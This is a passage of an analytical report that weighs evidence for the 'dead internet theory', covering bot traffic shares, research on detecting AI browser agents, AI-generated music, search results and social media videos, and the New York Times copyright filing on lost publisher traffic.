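| TechnologyChecker, from Cloudflare data | All requests | July–September 2025 | 30.1% |
| TechnologyChecker, from Cloudflare data | All requests | July–September 2026 | 35.5% |
| PPC Land, from Cloudflare data | Page requests | 2025 average | 56.5% |
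| Tom's Hardware, from Cloudflare data | Page requests | June 2026 | 57.5% |

The companies disagree even more about how much of the traffic is harmful. In *Bad Bots in the Agentic Age* (2026), Tim Chang, who runs application security products at Thales, puts malicious bots at 40% of all traffic, or about three-quarters of bot traffic. HUMAN Security finds harmless and malicious automation almost equally common. Cloudflare blocked or challenged about 6% of the traffic on its network in 2025, some of it for reasons its customers chose rather than because it looked dangerous. Each company decides what counts as malicious, and their customers attract different bots.

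All three sell protection against bots, so they benefit if website owners believe bots are taking over. Cloudflare is also preparing to let sites charge for access, which Cloudflare Radar's *Bot vs. Human* advertises beside its chart. I don't mean they invent their numbers, and the data that undermines Prince's claim came from Cloudflare itself. But a company with several correct figures to choose from has a reason to publicise the most alarming one.

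The share of requests made by bots also varies widely by country, so a worldwide average is a poor guide to any particular country. In June 2026, bots made 77% of requests from Singapore, which has many data centres, 49% of those from the United States and 12% of those from Mexico.

Changes in classification can also look like changes in traffic. On 24 September 2026, Cloudflare's worldwide bot share rose by about two percentage points in a day, and it also jumped in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare had started to label more requests as automated, because bot traffic is unlikely to have risen in unrelated countries on the same day. It would be unwise to treat the 39.6% average for the last week of September as a trend.

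### Agents grew by 7,851% from almost nothing

HUMAN Security reports that traffic from AI agents grew by 7,851% in 2025, to about 80 times its earlier level, but notes that the earlier level was very low. If agents made 10 of a site's million yearly visits, that growth would bring their visits to 795, still less than 0.1% of the total.

By December 2025, agents made up 1.7% of the AI-driven traffic that HUMAN Security observed. Training crawlers made up 74%, and scrapers that fetch current information for AI products made up 24%. The agents' share of all traffic must have been much smaller. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026), a HUMAN Security executive says that "about 2%" of the online traffic the company observed was agentic, which looks like the same figure with the wrong denominator. Cloudflare estimates that AI bots other than Googlebot made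 4.2% of page requests in 2025. If agents made 1.7% of those requests, they made roughly 0.07% of all page requests, or one in 1,400. The two companies have different customers and definitions, so the true share could easily be several times higher or lower.

The same problem affects HUMAN Security's finding that automated traffic grew eight times as fast as human traffic, by 23.5% against 3.1%. If bots produced half of the traffic in 2025, as the same executive says, these rates imply that they produced about 45.5% the year before. A gain of four or five points in a year is substantial, but smaller than "eight times faster" suggests.

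Thales reports that AI-driven bot attacks rose from two million to 25 million a day between 2024 and 2025. The company also says it blocked 17.2 trillion malicious bot requests in 2025, or about 47 billion a day. If each attack were a single request, AI-driven attacks would be about one in 1,900 of the blocked requests. An attack can involve many requests, so this comparison may understate the importance of AI-driven attacks, but we can't judge their importance from the growth rate alone.

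Agents may still become common. With another year of 7,851% growth, the site in the example would get about 63,000 agent visits. A third such year would bring five million, so the rate can't last, but it wouldn't need to last long for agents to become a large share of traffic.

What agents do on websites is more relevant to the dead internet theory than how fast they are growing. In HUMAN Security's data, 77% of agents' activity was on product and search pages, 9% on account pages, 5% on login pages and 2% at checkout. They were mostly shopping, and a shopping agent adds no more text to a site than a human shopper does.

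### How a website recognises an agent

Bots are easiest to recognise when they identify themselves. Most well-behaved bots include their name in each request, and the site can check whether the request came from an internet address that the operator has published. A newer system, Web Bot Auth, lets the operator attach a cryptographic signature, which is much harder to fake than a name. Cloudflare uses it to recognise "signed agents", which act under the control of an individual user.

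Many agents don't identify themselves, so sites also have to guess. Cloudflare scores each request and counts those with scores of 1 to 29 as bots and those with 30 or more as human. Such scores work best when bots look different from people, but many agents use an ordinary browser, sometimes on their user's own laptop.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested which clues remain. They built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop, or take part in a forum. They sent seven agents to it, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, and recruited 56 students to do the same tasks. The site recorded each visitor's browser fingerprint (details such as screen resolution, time zone and installed plug-ins) and how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse.

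The agents' behaviour was much more revealing than their browser fingerprints, which were of limited use, particularly when several agents shared one. Some agents pasted whole passages instead of typing them, jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page, or scrolled in sudden leaps. A classifier trained on these features detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. Cloudflare would presumably have counted the other six as people, so its bot share may be too low. HUMAN Security's figures for agents have the same weakness, because it can count only those it recognises.

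*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that could answer only "human" or "bot". The test data included recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out), simulated data for conventional bots, and 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. Three of the four detectors labelled between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human. When the researchers retrained detectors with "agent" as a third possible answer, those detectors caught every agent in all 30 runs.

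Two measurements were enough to catch all the agents: how often the mouse produced any signal, and how many clicks came without the mouse first moving to the spot. A person makes small mouse movements before clicking, whereas the software that controls an agent's browser issues the click directly. The detectors therefore identified the control software rather than anything about how a language model thinks.

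The perfect score probably wouldn't be repeated on a real website. All the agent sessions came from one model using one kind of control software. The humans solved CAPTCHAs while the agents filled in forms and read Wikipedia, so the detectors may have partly learned to tell the tasks apart. Choudhary and colleagues blame the errors on having only two labels, but their fourth detector caught every agent with the same two labels. They may be right that it succeeded because of coincidental clues, but those clues might still be good enough for a website owner who wants to catch agents.

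A better objection to the labels "human" and "bot" is that neither fits an agent, even when the detector works perfectly. If you ask an agent to find a cheap train ticket, you choose the journey, read the result and pay, while the software does the clicking. The railway might reasonably count the visit as a customer's, but an advertiser on the same page would not, because nobody saw the advertisement. Labelling the visit a bot's would also group it with attempts to test stolen passwords, while labelling it human would hide the automation.

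Companies have begun to sort bots into more categories. Chang writes that Thales, which used to sort bots into good and bad, has added AI agents as a third kind. The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* describes separate settings for bots that index pages for search, collect training data, or act for users. Cloudflare announced that from 15 September 2026 it would block the last two kinds by default on pages with ads, since a site that shows ads presumably wants human visitors. The charts that journalists quote still divide traffic only into human and bot, so an agent buying its user a ticket and a crawler copying an entire newspaper both add to the bot share.

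### Visitors and authors

Fortune covered these figures in July 2026 under the headline "Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right". The title shown in search results and browser tabs, *Dead Internet Theory was partly right* (Osmonbekov, 2026), is more cautious. The article says non-human dominance of the internet has become "a measurable fact". It also quotes PitchBook analyst Rudy Yang on how much information is missing, and explains that no company can observe the entire web. It says Thales places the crossover in 2023, which is doubtful because Imperva's figure for that year was 49.6% and the series didn't return to a majority until 2024.

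Machines make most of the page requests on Cloudflare's network, so the headline is defensible if "activity" in the definition of the theory includes every request to a server. But people who say the internet feels dead are complaining about what they read and who replies to them, and a crawler's visit changes neither. The bot share of traffic doesn't measure how much of the content machines wrote. For example, it would be two-thirds for a human-written blog post opened by ten people and 20 crawlers, and zero for a post written by a language model and opened only by people.

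By Fortune's standard, the theory was already right in 2016, when Imperva also found that bots made up most web traffic. IlluminatiPirate dated the internet's death to about the same time. But people wrote nearly all the text on the web in 2016, whereas about a quarter of pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. Imperva and Thales's bot share barely changed over that period, so it is a poor guide to how much of the web's text is AI-generated.

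Bot traffic can still affect what people see if a website counts bots as human visitors. HUMAN Security's researchers found AI agents generating fake visits that seemed to come from social media, which made pages look more popular than they were. A site that promotes its most visited articles could then recommend an article to people because bots had opened it.

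## How much AI-generated content do people actually see?

Fully AI-generated songs make up over half of the music delivered to the streaming service Deezer on its busiest days, but no more than about 3% of its streams. The share is much higher in some other places, such as TikTok, where about a quarter of the top results for a set of popular hashtags contained AI-generated images or video in June 2025. Nobody has measured exposure for the internet as a whole, so music, search and social media have to be considered separately.

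Exposure differs from prevalence because people don't choose songs or pages at random. They follow links, click on one of the first few search results, or watch whatever a recommendation system puts in front of them. (A recommendation system is software that selects items for each user, usually by predicting what that person will click on, watch or play.) Suppose p is the AI share of the songs on a service, and a and h are the average numbers of plays for an AI song and a human song. Then

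AI share of plays = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × h)

If half the songs on a streaming service are AI-generated but the average human song gets 30 times as many plays, AI songs get one play in 31, or about 3%. If the service promoted AI songs enough to give them three times as many plays as human ones, their share would be 75%. On the web, links probably reduce how much AI text people see, because Visokay and colleagues found that it is least common on the most central sites.

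### Music on Deezer

Deezer has published the clearest figures. Its October announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day and that such tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams.

Most of those streams don't come from listeners. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means somebody has bots play the songs to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks is 15% of the 1–3%, or 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Someone who plays 1,000 songs a month would hear between one and five of them.

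That range may be too low. Deezer gives 85% as the maximum fraudulent share, and its mid-2025 figure of about 70% would put genuine listening at 0.3% to 0.9%. Its detector may also miss some AI tracks, and the count leaves out songs that people made with some help from AI.

Exposure has also grown. The table combines the October figures with earlier Deezer figures reported in Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026).

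| Date | AI tracks per day | AI share of uploads | AI share of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% |
| April 2026 | About 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

Between November and April, the AI share of streams at least doubled, while the AI share of uploads rose by less than a third. But most of the additional streams may be fraudulent.

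Part of the gap between uploads and streams exists because people mostly play songs that are already on the service. One day's uploads would get a small share of streams even if humans had made them all. In July 2026, Deezer began deleting AI tracks that nobody had played for at least six months, along with those that fraudsters had promoted with fake plays, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. The six-month rule suggests that many AI tracks had no audience.

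Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. Deezer researcher Manuel Moussallam told Michigan Public (2025) that the company removed them partly to find out how many people would play them without being steered towards them. The low figure therefore comes from a service that tries not to promote AI music, and may not apply to others. The Star reports that AI-generated bands get millions of streams on Spotify without listeners being told how the music was made.

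Deezer's new users offer one clue about other services. Nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, according to *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026). In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none.

A newcomer needs only one AI-generated track to be counted, so the figure can be high even if such tracks are rare. Suppose each newcomer brought 500 songs. If one song in 600 were AI-generated, and these were spread randomly, 57% of newcomers would have at least one. Detection errors could also inflate the figure. A detector that wrongly flagged one human-made song in 1,000 would flag at least one song in 39% of those playlists even if none were AI-generated. AI songs probably reach many people on other services without their noticing, but they could still be a tiny part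 of what those people hear.

### Search results and chatbots' sources

Graphite, the marketing agency that found that AI writes about half of new articles, has also studied how often such articles appear in Google. For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, it collected the first two pages of results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025 and kept the English-language articles and lists. Its detector classified 14% of them as mostly AI-generated, but only 7% of those ranked first.

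Graphite used the same detector for its 2025 count of new articles. Correcting for the detector's error rates lowers the 14% to about 10%, and the 7% for first place to about 3%. The corrected figures assume that the detector is equally accurate on articles that rank in Google, which may not be true.

The 14% is well below the 50% for new articles, but search results also include articles from before ChatGPT, so the gap doesn't show that Google filters out AI writing.

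Graphite has better evidence that AI articles rank lower. They made up a smaller share of the top three results than of results after the tenth. When Graphite compared a random AI page with a random human-written page for the same search term, the human-written page also tended to rank higher. This doesn't prove that Google penalises AI text, since AI articles may be more common on obscure sites that would rank poorly anyway. Graphite's earlier study, *Pure AI Content Rarely Ranks*, found a similar overall share of 12%, with only about 3% of pages almost entirely AI-generated. It used a different detector, so the two studies don't establish a trend.

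*DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026), an academic audit of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, found less of a disadvantage. Between February and August 2025, the researchers searched for the titles of 10,000 random articles from the how-to site wikiHow and collected the top 20 results for each. They classified whole websites instead of single pages by running an AI detector on 15 pages per site and combining the scores, which reduces the effect of mistakes on any one page. In tests, this method wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human-written sites.

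Of the 18,169 sites the researchers could classify, 13.6% consisted mostly of machine-written text. At least one such site appeared in the top 10 results for 43.8% of the searches and in the top 20 for 63.5%. These percentages can mislead, because a search counts even if 19 of its 20 results lead to human-written sites. The machine-written sites appeared an average of 6.1 times each, so they made up about 15,000 of some 200,000 results, or about 7.5%. The true share must be higher, because the researchers could classify fewer than a third of the sites in the results.

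Bing ranked the machine-written sites only slightly lower than the rest, at a median position of 12 versus 11. This may reflect a real difference between Bing and Google, or the different searches and definitions in the two studies. I would trust the audit's method more, because its researchers tested it on thousands of sites and don't sell search marketing, but how-to questions are only one kind of search. Both studies date from 2025, and AI text has spread since then.

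Chatbots that search the web cite AI-generated pages at a similar rate. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran Pangram's detector on the sources the chatbots cited. The detector flagged about 16% of the distinct sources as AI-generated. Graphite found that 18% of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited were AI-generated.

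Somebody who reads only the chatbot's answer, however, is reading only AI-generated text. A count of all the AI text people read would have to include these answers, and would probably be much higher than any figure for search results. But people who open ChatGPT know that a machine wrote what they are reading, so this isn't the exposure that people who invoke the dead internet theory usually complain about.

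### Videos and posts in social media feeds

Feeds are harder to study than search results because each user gets a different one. Someone who watches AI-generated cat videos to the end will get more of them than someone who scrolls past. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying search results within an app or by creating an account with no history, but neither method measures what an established user sees in their feed.

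*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group AI Forensics, examined the top 30 TikTok and Instagram search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland. The hashtags covered Donald Trump, Volodymyr Zelensky, the pope, health and history, in English and the local languages. Two people independently judged whether each post contained AI-generated imagery, without seeing its labels or hashtags. After practising, they disagreed about only 4% of posts.

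On TikTok, 183 of 720 results (25%) contained AI imagery on 16 June 2025, and 161 of 690 (23%) did ten days later. On Instagram, the share was between 2% and 5%, because the report's text and table give different figures. On both apps, over 80% of the AI content looked like photographs or filmed footage.

The 25% isn't an estimate for TikTok as a whole. The team chose some subjects because AI images of them had already gone viral, such as the pope in a designer coat, and this presumably raised the share. A post could also count more than once if it appeared under several hashtags or in several countries. Still, none of the hashtags was about AI, so people who searched for news of the pope or for health advice saw many AI images they hadn't asked for.

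Kapwing, which makes video-editing software, got a higher figure using new accounts. Constantin (2026), in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, reports that 59% of the videos TikTok showed to new accounts were "AI slop", meaning low-quality, mass-produced AI content. The study covered 10,742 videos in all, but Southern (2026), in *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*, notes that the 59% comes from the new-account test.

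Kapwing had done a similar test on YouTube in late 2025. Of the first 500 Shorts (YouTube's short vertical videos) shown to a new account, 104, or 21%, were AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*. None of the first 16 was AI-generated. There would be only about a 2% chance of that if the 500 videos had been in random order, so the feed probably changed during the test. Kapwing said that only Google could tell whether its algorithm favoured AI videos or just had many to choose from.

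AI Forensics studied TikTok search results in three countries, while Kapwing studied the app's recommendations for new accounts, so the rise from 25% to 59% doesn't mean that exposure more than doubled in a year. Kapwing's figure may be typical of somebody's first hour on TikTok, but it is a poor guide to what long-time users see. AI Forensics' independent audit is the better evidence of the two.

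The available counts of AI-written posts come from companies that sell AI detectors. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Mangla and Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero's AI Vision tool had scanned 43 million social media posts since mid-July and flagged over 18% of them, including 42% of those on LinkedIn. Pangram had already estimated that 41% of LinkedIn posts showed signs of AI, according to *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?* (Hutchinson, 2026).

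The two companies' agreement on LinkedIn is mildly reassuring, but neither figure measures how many people read the flagged posts. Many of those posts probably come from real people, since LinkedIn is full of users who want to sound professional without spending much time writing.

### Why AI content can pay so well

A small share of AI posts can reach very large audiences. The best-known examples are the "Shrimp Jesus" images, realistic pictures combining Jesus with shrimp, which spread on Facebook in 2024. Similar images were still circulating in 2025.

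By 2026, some AI characters had regular followings. Jean Philanthrope, the shadow-boxer, had about 238,000 Instagram followers, a fairly modest number. Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian YouTube channel about an AI-generated monkey, had about 2.07 billion views, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds 21% of New YouTube Shorts Are AI-Generated*, which summarises Kapwing's research. Kapwing estimated that the channel earned about $4.25 million a year. Among 15,000 of the most popular channels, it found 278 that posted only AI content. These were less than 2% of the sample, but together they had 63 billion views and estimated advertising revenue of $117 million a year. Both revenue figures are an outsider's estimates.

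Mass-producing AI videos can be profitable because platforms such as YouTube share advertising revenue with people whose videos attract views, even if AI made the videos. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one clip in 1,000 gets a million views and earns $1,000, while the others earn nothing. If each clip costs $50 to film, 1,000 of them cost $50,000, and the operator loses money. If AI makes each one for 50 cents, they cost $500, and the operator doubles the money. The website 404 Media has compared this strategy to a "brute force" attack, in which someone tries every combination of a lock until one works.

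In the example, the strategy produces 999 clips that hardly anyone watches and one that gets a million views. The operator doesn't need to know in advance which clip will succeed, because the recommendation system tests them on viewers.

Accounts that specialize in AI content seem to post much of it. Stanusch and colleagues found that accounts built around automated AI production had posted over 80% of the AI content in their TikTok results, but only about 15% of it on Instagram. They suggest that TikTok may be more profitable for such accounts because its main feed can make a video go viral even if its creator has few followers. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

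Websites can make money in the same way. *DeGenTWeb* describes 18 machine-written sites that shared one Google advertising account. Each covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited all its articles to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together they had more than 290,000 posts. Across a broad sample of the web, about 80% of machine-written sites had a clear financial motive, compared with 60% of other sites. The machine-written sites were also less likely to offer subscriptions or newsletters, which suggests that their owners want visitors from search engines but don't much care whether those visitors return.

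Fraudsters on Deezer can have software write a song and bots play it, and they need no human audience as long as the streaming service pays them. This is probably the closest thing to the dead internet in any of the data, but it has little effect on what people hear because the bots are the ones listening. Deezer says it excludes streams from royalty payments when it detects such manipulation.

### Platforms that invite AI content

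Social media companies complain about AI slop while giving their users tools to make it. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes platforms that encourage the use of AI while trying to limit the slop. These aims are partly compatible, since a company can want good AI videos and not bad ones, but the same tools make both.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has planned for AI accounts of its own. In December 2024, Connor Hayes, one of its vice-presidents, told the Financial Times that Meta expected AI characters to exist on its platforms in much the same way as accounts do, with biographies and profile pictures. A week or so later, users found and ridiculed some AI-run profiles left over from a 2023 test, and Meta deleted them. Deleting them did not commit Meta to abandoning the idea. Meta's public discussion of the plan fits poorly with the conspiratorial version of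 the dead internet theory, which assumes secrecy.

Meta also runs Vibes, a video feed in which every clip is AI-generated. It began inside the Meta AI app, and by 6 February 2026 Meta was testing it as a separate app, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI's Sora* (2026). Social Media Today reported that the first version was available in Brazil and Mexico. Meta cited "strong early traction" as its reason for the test.

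Altman's company, OpenAI, launched a similar feed at the end of September 2025, about four weeks after he remarked on LLM-run accounts. Users of the app, called Sora, made and shared AI videos. It passed a million downloads in about a week and a half, faster than ChatGPT had, and was for a time the most popular free app in Apple's App Store, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026). Interest faded after OpenAI stopped people from making videos of celebrities without their consent.

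OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to OpenAI's narrower focus and a shortage of computing power, so the closure is only weak evidence that people don't want to watch AI videos. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the version other companies could build into their products.

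*Measured from the feed* (2026) recorded 3.3 million public videos on Sora in 54 days between February and April 2026, or about 61,000 a day, even though Sora was in decline. Adding other companies' published figures gives a total of about 6.2 billion AI videos a year, of which xAI's Grok Imagine accounts for some 3.8 billion. This total counts videos made, including private ones that nobody else may have watched. By comparison, one channel about a monkey had a third as many views as there are videos in that total.

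People who open Sora or Vibes have chosen to watch AI videos, so showing them some isn't deceptive. A clip can become deceptive when somebody reposts it elsewhere. AI Forensics found a TikTok video of an explosion, presented as real footage from Iran, that came from a YouTube channel devoted to AI-generated explosions. The creator had disclosed that the video was AI-generated, but viewers of the TikTok copy saw no such notice.

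## What harm does AI-generated content do to the web and to later AI models?

Publishers have probably already lost a noticeable share of their search-engine visitors to AI answers, but no public evidence shows that AI-generated text on the web has made the leading AI models worse. These are separate worries, though either problem would leave models with less good human writing to learn from.

One worry is that when chatbots answer questions using newspapers' work, readers don't visit the newspapers, whose income falls until they pay for less reporting. The web could lose human writers this way even if bots posted nothing. Whether or not publishers lose income, new AI models can also lose variety and accuracy if developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones. Researchers call this model collapse.

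### The "doom loop" filing

The most quoted evidence for the economic worry comes from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and the other plaintiffs now include the Daily News group of newspapers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag. According to Rijo's *Microsoft measured Copilot cutting publisher clicks by up to 94%* (2026), the plaintiffs refiled a 92-page brief on 17 September 2026 with most of its redactions lifted.

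The brief quotes an internal Microsoft document whose author wrote that the company's AI content strategy "has started a 'doom loop'" that would hurt both the company's models and the entire web. *‘Doom Loop’* (Koebler, 2026) gives the passage in full. The document's author thought it highly unusual for a product to threaten "the economic foundations of its essential suppliers", meaning the people who write what the models learn from.

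Reporters disagree about who wrote this. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Director Admitted in Internal Document*, attributes it to Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science, while AV Club's *Microsoft execs admit AI news is unleashing a "doom loop" on journalism* attributes it to an unnamed executive. In other documents, Hecht wrote that people would come to see AI training as an "astonishing theft". Constantin (2026), in *'The largest theft of labor in human history'*, notes that Hecht is a research scientist, not a board member or the chief executive.

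Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from products that were already "largely substitutive", according to Katz (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that chatbots give people information on the spot that they once had to get from the source. An OpenAI engineer testified that "no matter how prominently we show the links, users won't click".

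The plaintiffs' lawyers chose these remarks from a large body of emails, memos and testimony to persuade a judge. Any company with thousands of employees will have produced some alarming memos, and the lawyers had no reason to quote the reassuring ones. The remarks still deserve some weight, because the people who made them had good data and no obvious motive to exaggerate the harm their own products did. "Doom loop" is one employee's prediction, but the filing also contains more than predictions, which makes it much more interesting.

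### A fall of up to 94%, compared with what?

It also includes Microsoft's comparison of click-through rates, the percentage of times a link is clicked when it appears, for the plaintiffs' websites. The rates were 87% to 93% lower for New York Times sites, 83% to 91% lower for Daily News sites and 51% to 94% lower for Ziff Davis sites.

According to Rijo, Microsoft compared Bing Chat, its chatbot, with Bing's ordinary web search, site by site. *Court Filing Quotes OpenAI Engineer* (Southern, 2026) describes the data in the same way. Microsoft wasn't comparing one year with another, but some reports describe the difference as a collapse over time. AV Club writes that Bing click-through rates on Times articles have dropped by 83–93% since AI summaries became widespread, and Koebler writes that clicks to news sites "fully cratered".

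The number of clicks a newspaper loses to a chatbot depends on both the chatbot's click rate and how much searching moves to it. Suppose that people click a newspaper's link 10 times for every 100 times it appears in ordinary search, but only once per 100 in the chatbot, a rate 90% lower. If a tenth of the link's appearances move from search to the chatbot, the newspaper gets 9.1 clicks where it used to get 10, a loss of 9%. It would lose 90% only if everybody gave up ordinary search. People may also ask a chatbot questions that would never have led them to a newspaper.

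In July 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted Jordi Ribas, who oversaw search at Microsoft, as saying that Bing had sent more traffic to publishers since it added a chatbot. That could be true even though people clicked less often per link, if the chatbot attracted enough new users to Bing to raise total clicks.

Other figures in the brief suggest that chatbots do replace some visits. During a search, 87.78% of ChatGPT users visit no outside website, compared with 26.91% of Google users. MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* describes a leaked OpenAI file showing that ChatGPT displayed links to one publisher's page 610,775 times and users clicked 4,238 times, or 0.69%. But in a Microsoft survey, only 37.2% of Copilot users said they would otherwise have used a conventional search engine. Publishers probably lost no search clicks from most of the others, though some of those users might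 have gone straight to a news site.

The brief also cites a survey of Times subscribers who use ChatGPT for news, 36% of whom said they no longer needed news from the Times. They were still subscribers when surveyed, so the figure doesn't show that the Times lost subscriptions. They may cancel later, or they may be paying for other features, such as the crossword and recipes.

### The companies' reply and the state of the case

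OpenAI and Microsoft argue that training on published articles is fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft exec says AI training might be the "largest labor theft"*, they argue that a model learns from articles much as a student learns from books, and that its output is sufficiently different from the articles. AV Club reports that the US Justice Department has backed the companies on training.

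OpenAI and Microsoft also say that their chatbots rarely reproduce articles. According to PPC Land, OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and the plaintiffs' experts found similarly low rates. Microsoft reported that 59,545 of 8.2 million Copilot conversations, about 0.7%, shared at least 16 words with the plaintiffs' news content (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*).

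That is a good answer to the charge that people use ChatGPT to read newspapers for free, word for word, but a poor one to the charge that its summaries replace the newspapers. A two-sentence summary is enough for a reader who wants to know why the council closed the swimming pool, and fresh wording doesn't give that reader any more reason to visit the local paper.

Harm to the market for the original work is one of four legal factors in deciding whether a use is fair, so Turley's word "substitutive" could hurt OpenAI's defense. The privacy consultant Alan Chapell thinks it "likely eviscerates the fair use defense". Another lawyer called the documents damaging but not decisive, because courts have still found some AI training transformative. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an article that an AI drafted and people edited, reports both opinions.

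Both sides have asked the judge, Sidney Stein, for summary judgment, a decision on the disputed claims without a trial. The case was still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). A ruling would settle who owes whom money but wouldn't establish how many readers publishers have lost.

### Measuring publishers' lost traffic

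The most useful independent evidence concerns Google, which sends publishers far more visitors than any chatbot. In 2024 it began putting AI Overviews, short AI-written answers, above its ordinary results. Chapekis and Lieb (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. People clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to results pages without an AI summary, but on only 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of those visits.

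The summaries probably didn't cause the whole gap in clicks, because Google tends to show them for questions, which people often ask without wanting to visit any particular site. Even if the summaries did cause all of it, they would have reduced total clicks by only about 8% at that time, since they appeared in about 18% of searches and nearly halved the clicks on those. Google has expanded its AI features since then.

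The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2026* reports a larger fall. Data from the analytics company Chartbeat on more than 2,500 news sites show that their visits from Google search fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025. AI answers are an obvious possible cause, but November 2024 was also the month of an American presidential election, when people look up an unusual amount of news, and Google frequently changes how it ranks sites. AI answers could have caused most of the fall or less than half of it, and we can't determine which from the total alone.

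Digiday's *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic* gives a figure between these estimates. The largest drop comes from DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail. It told the British competition regulator that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That figure is the worst case, and DMG Media gave it to a regulator with power over Google.

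Google's AI features also send some visitors to websites. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out of the features as a test and estimated that they had supplied about a fifth of its clicks from Google. But clicks on the site's regular listings may have risen after it opted out, so some of those visitors might have come anyway. This kind of experiment is the right way to measure the effect, but it needs a few hundred sites instead of one.

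The evidence indicates that publishers are losing search traffic, but the loss is more likely a tenth to a third than nine-tenths, and it varies between publishers. A news site that depends on breaking stories may lose little, because people want the latest details, but a site that mostly answers questions like "how long to boil an egg" is at greater risk.

### Do fewer readers mean less writing?

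The doom loop also requires publishers to respond to lost traffic by producing less, and this is its least studied step. Newspapers were cutting staff long before ChatGPT, mainly because advertising had moved to Google, Facebook and classified ad sites. A newspaper that lays off reporters in 2026 may blame AI, but it might have laid them off anyway.

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, provides better evidence. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that activity there fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to other forums. The comparison was with similar forums in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was hard to get, and with mathematics forums, whose questions ChatGPT then answered badly. The remaining posts on Stack Overflow received about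 the same ratings as before, so the decline was not limited to poor posts.

Programmers stopped asking questions publicly on Stack Overflow because they could ask ChatGPT in private. Lost income can't explain the decline, since nobody paid the people who wrote there. Later models still lose training data, as they would if a publisher closed, because the answers people would have written for everyone to read were never written.

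Publishers used to let search engines copy their pages in return for readers, but they now get far fewer readers for each page copied. According to Cloudflare, Google's crawler fetched about two pages for every visitor it sent in 2015 and 18 by June 2025, while OpenAI's fetched 1,500. Some of that crawling supplies training data. Fetching a page doesn't in itself take a reader away, but publishers can't support themselves on crawler visits.

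Licensing payments could break the loop if they are large enough to replace the income publishers lose when readers no longer click through to their sites. David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers that negotiates licences, says that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral have all signed deals with publishers. But AI companies have good reasons to make deals with the New York Times and almost none to negotiate with a village newspaper or a hobbyist who reviews vacuum cleaners.

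### Model collapse in a bell curve

A simple example shows how model collapse works. We start with a normal distribution, or bell curve, which is fully described by its mean and its variance (a measure of spread). We draw n samples from it and fit a new bell curve to them using their mean and their average squared distance from that mean. Then we discard the samples, draw n new ones from the fitted curve, and repeat. The curve represents a language model, and the samples represent the text it learns from and produces.

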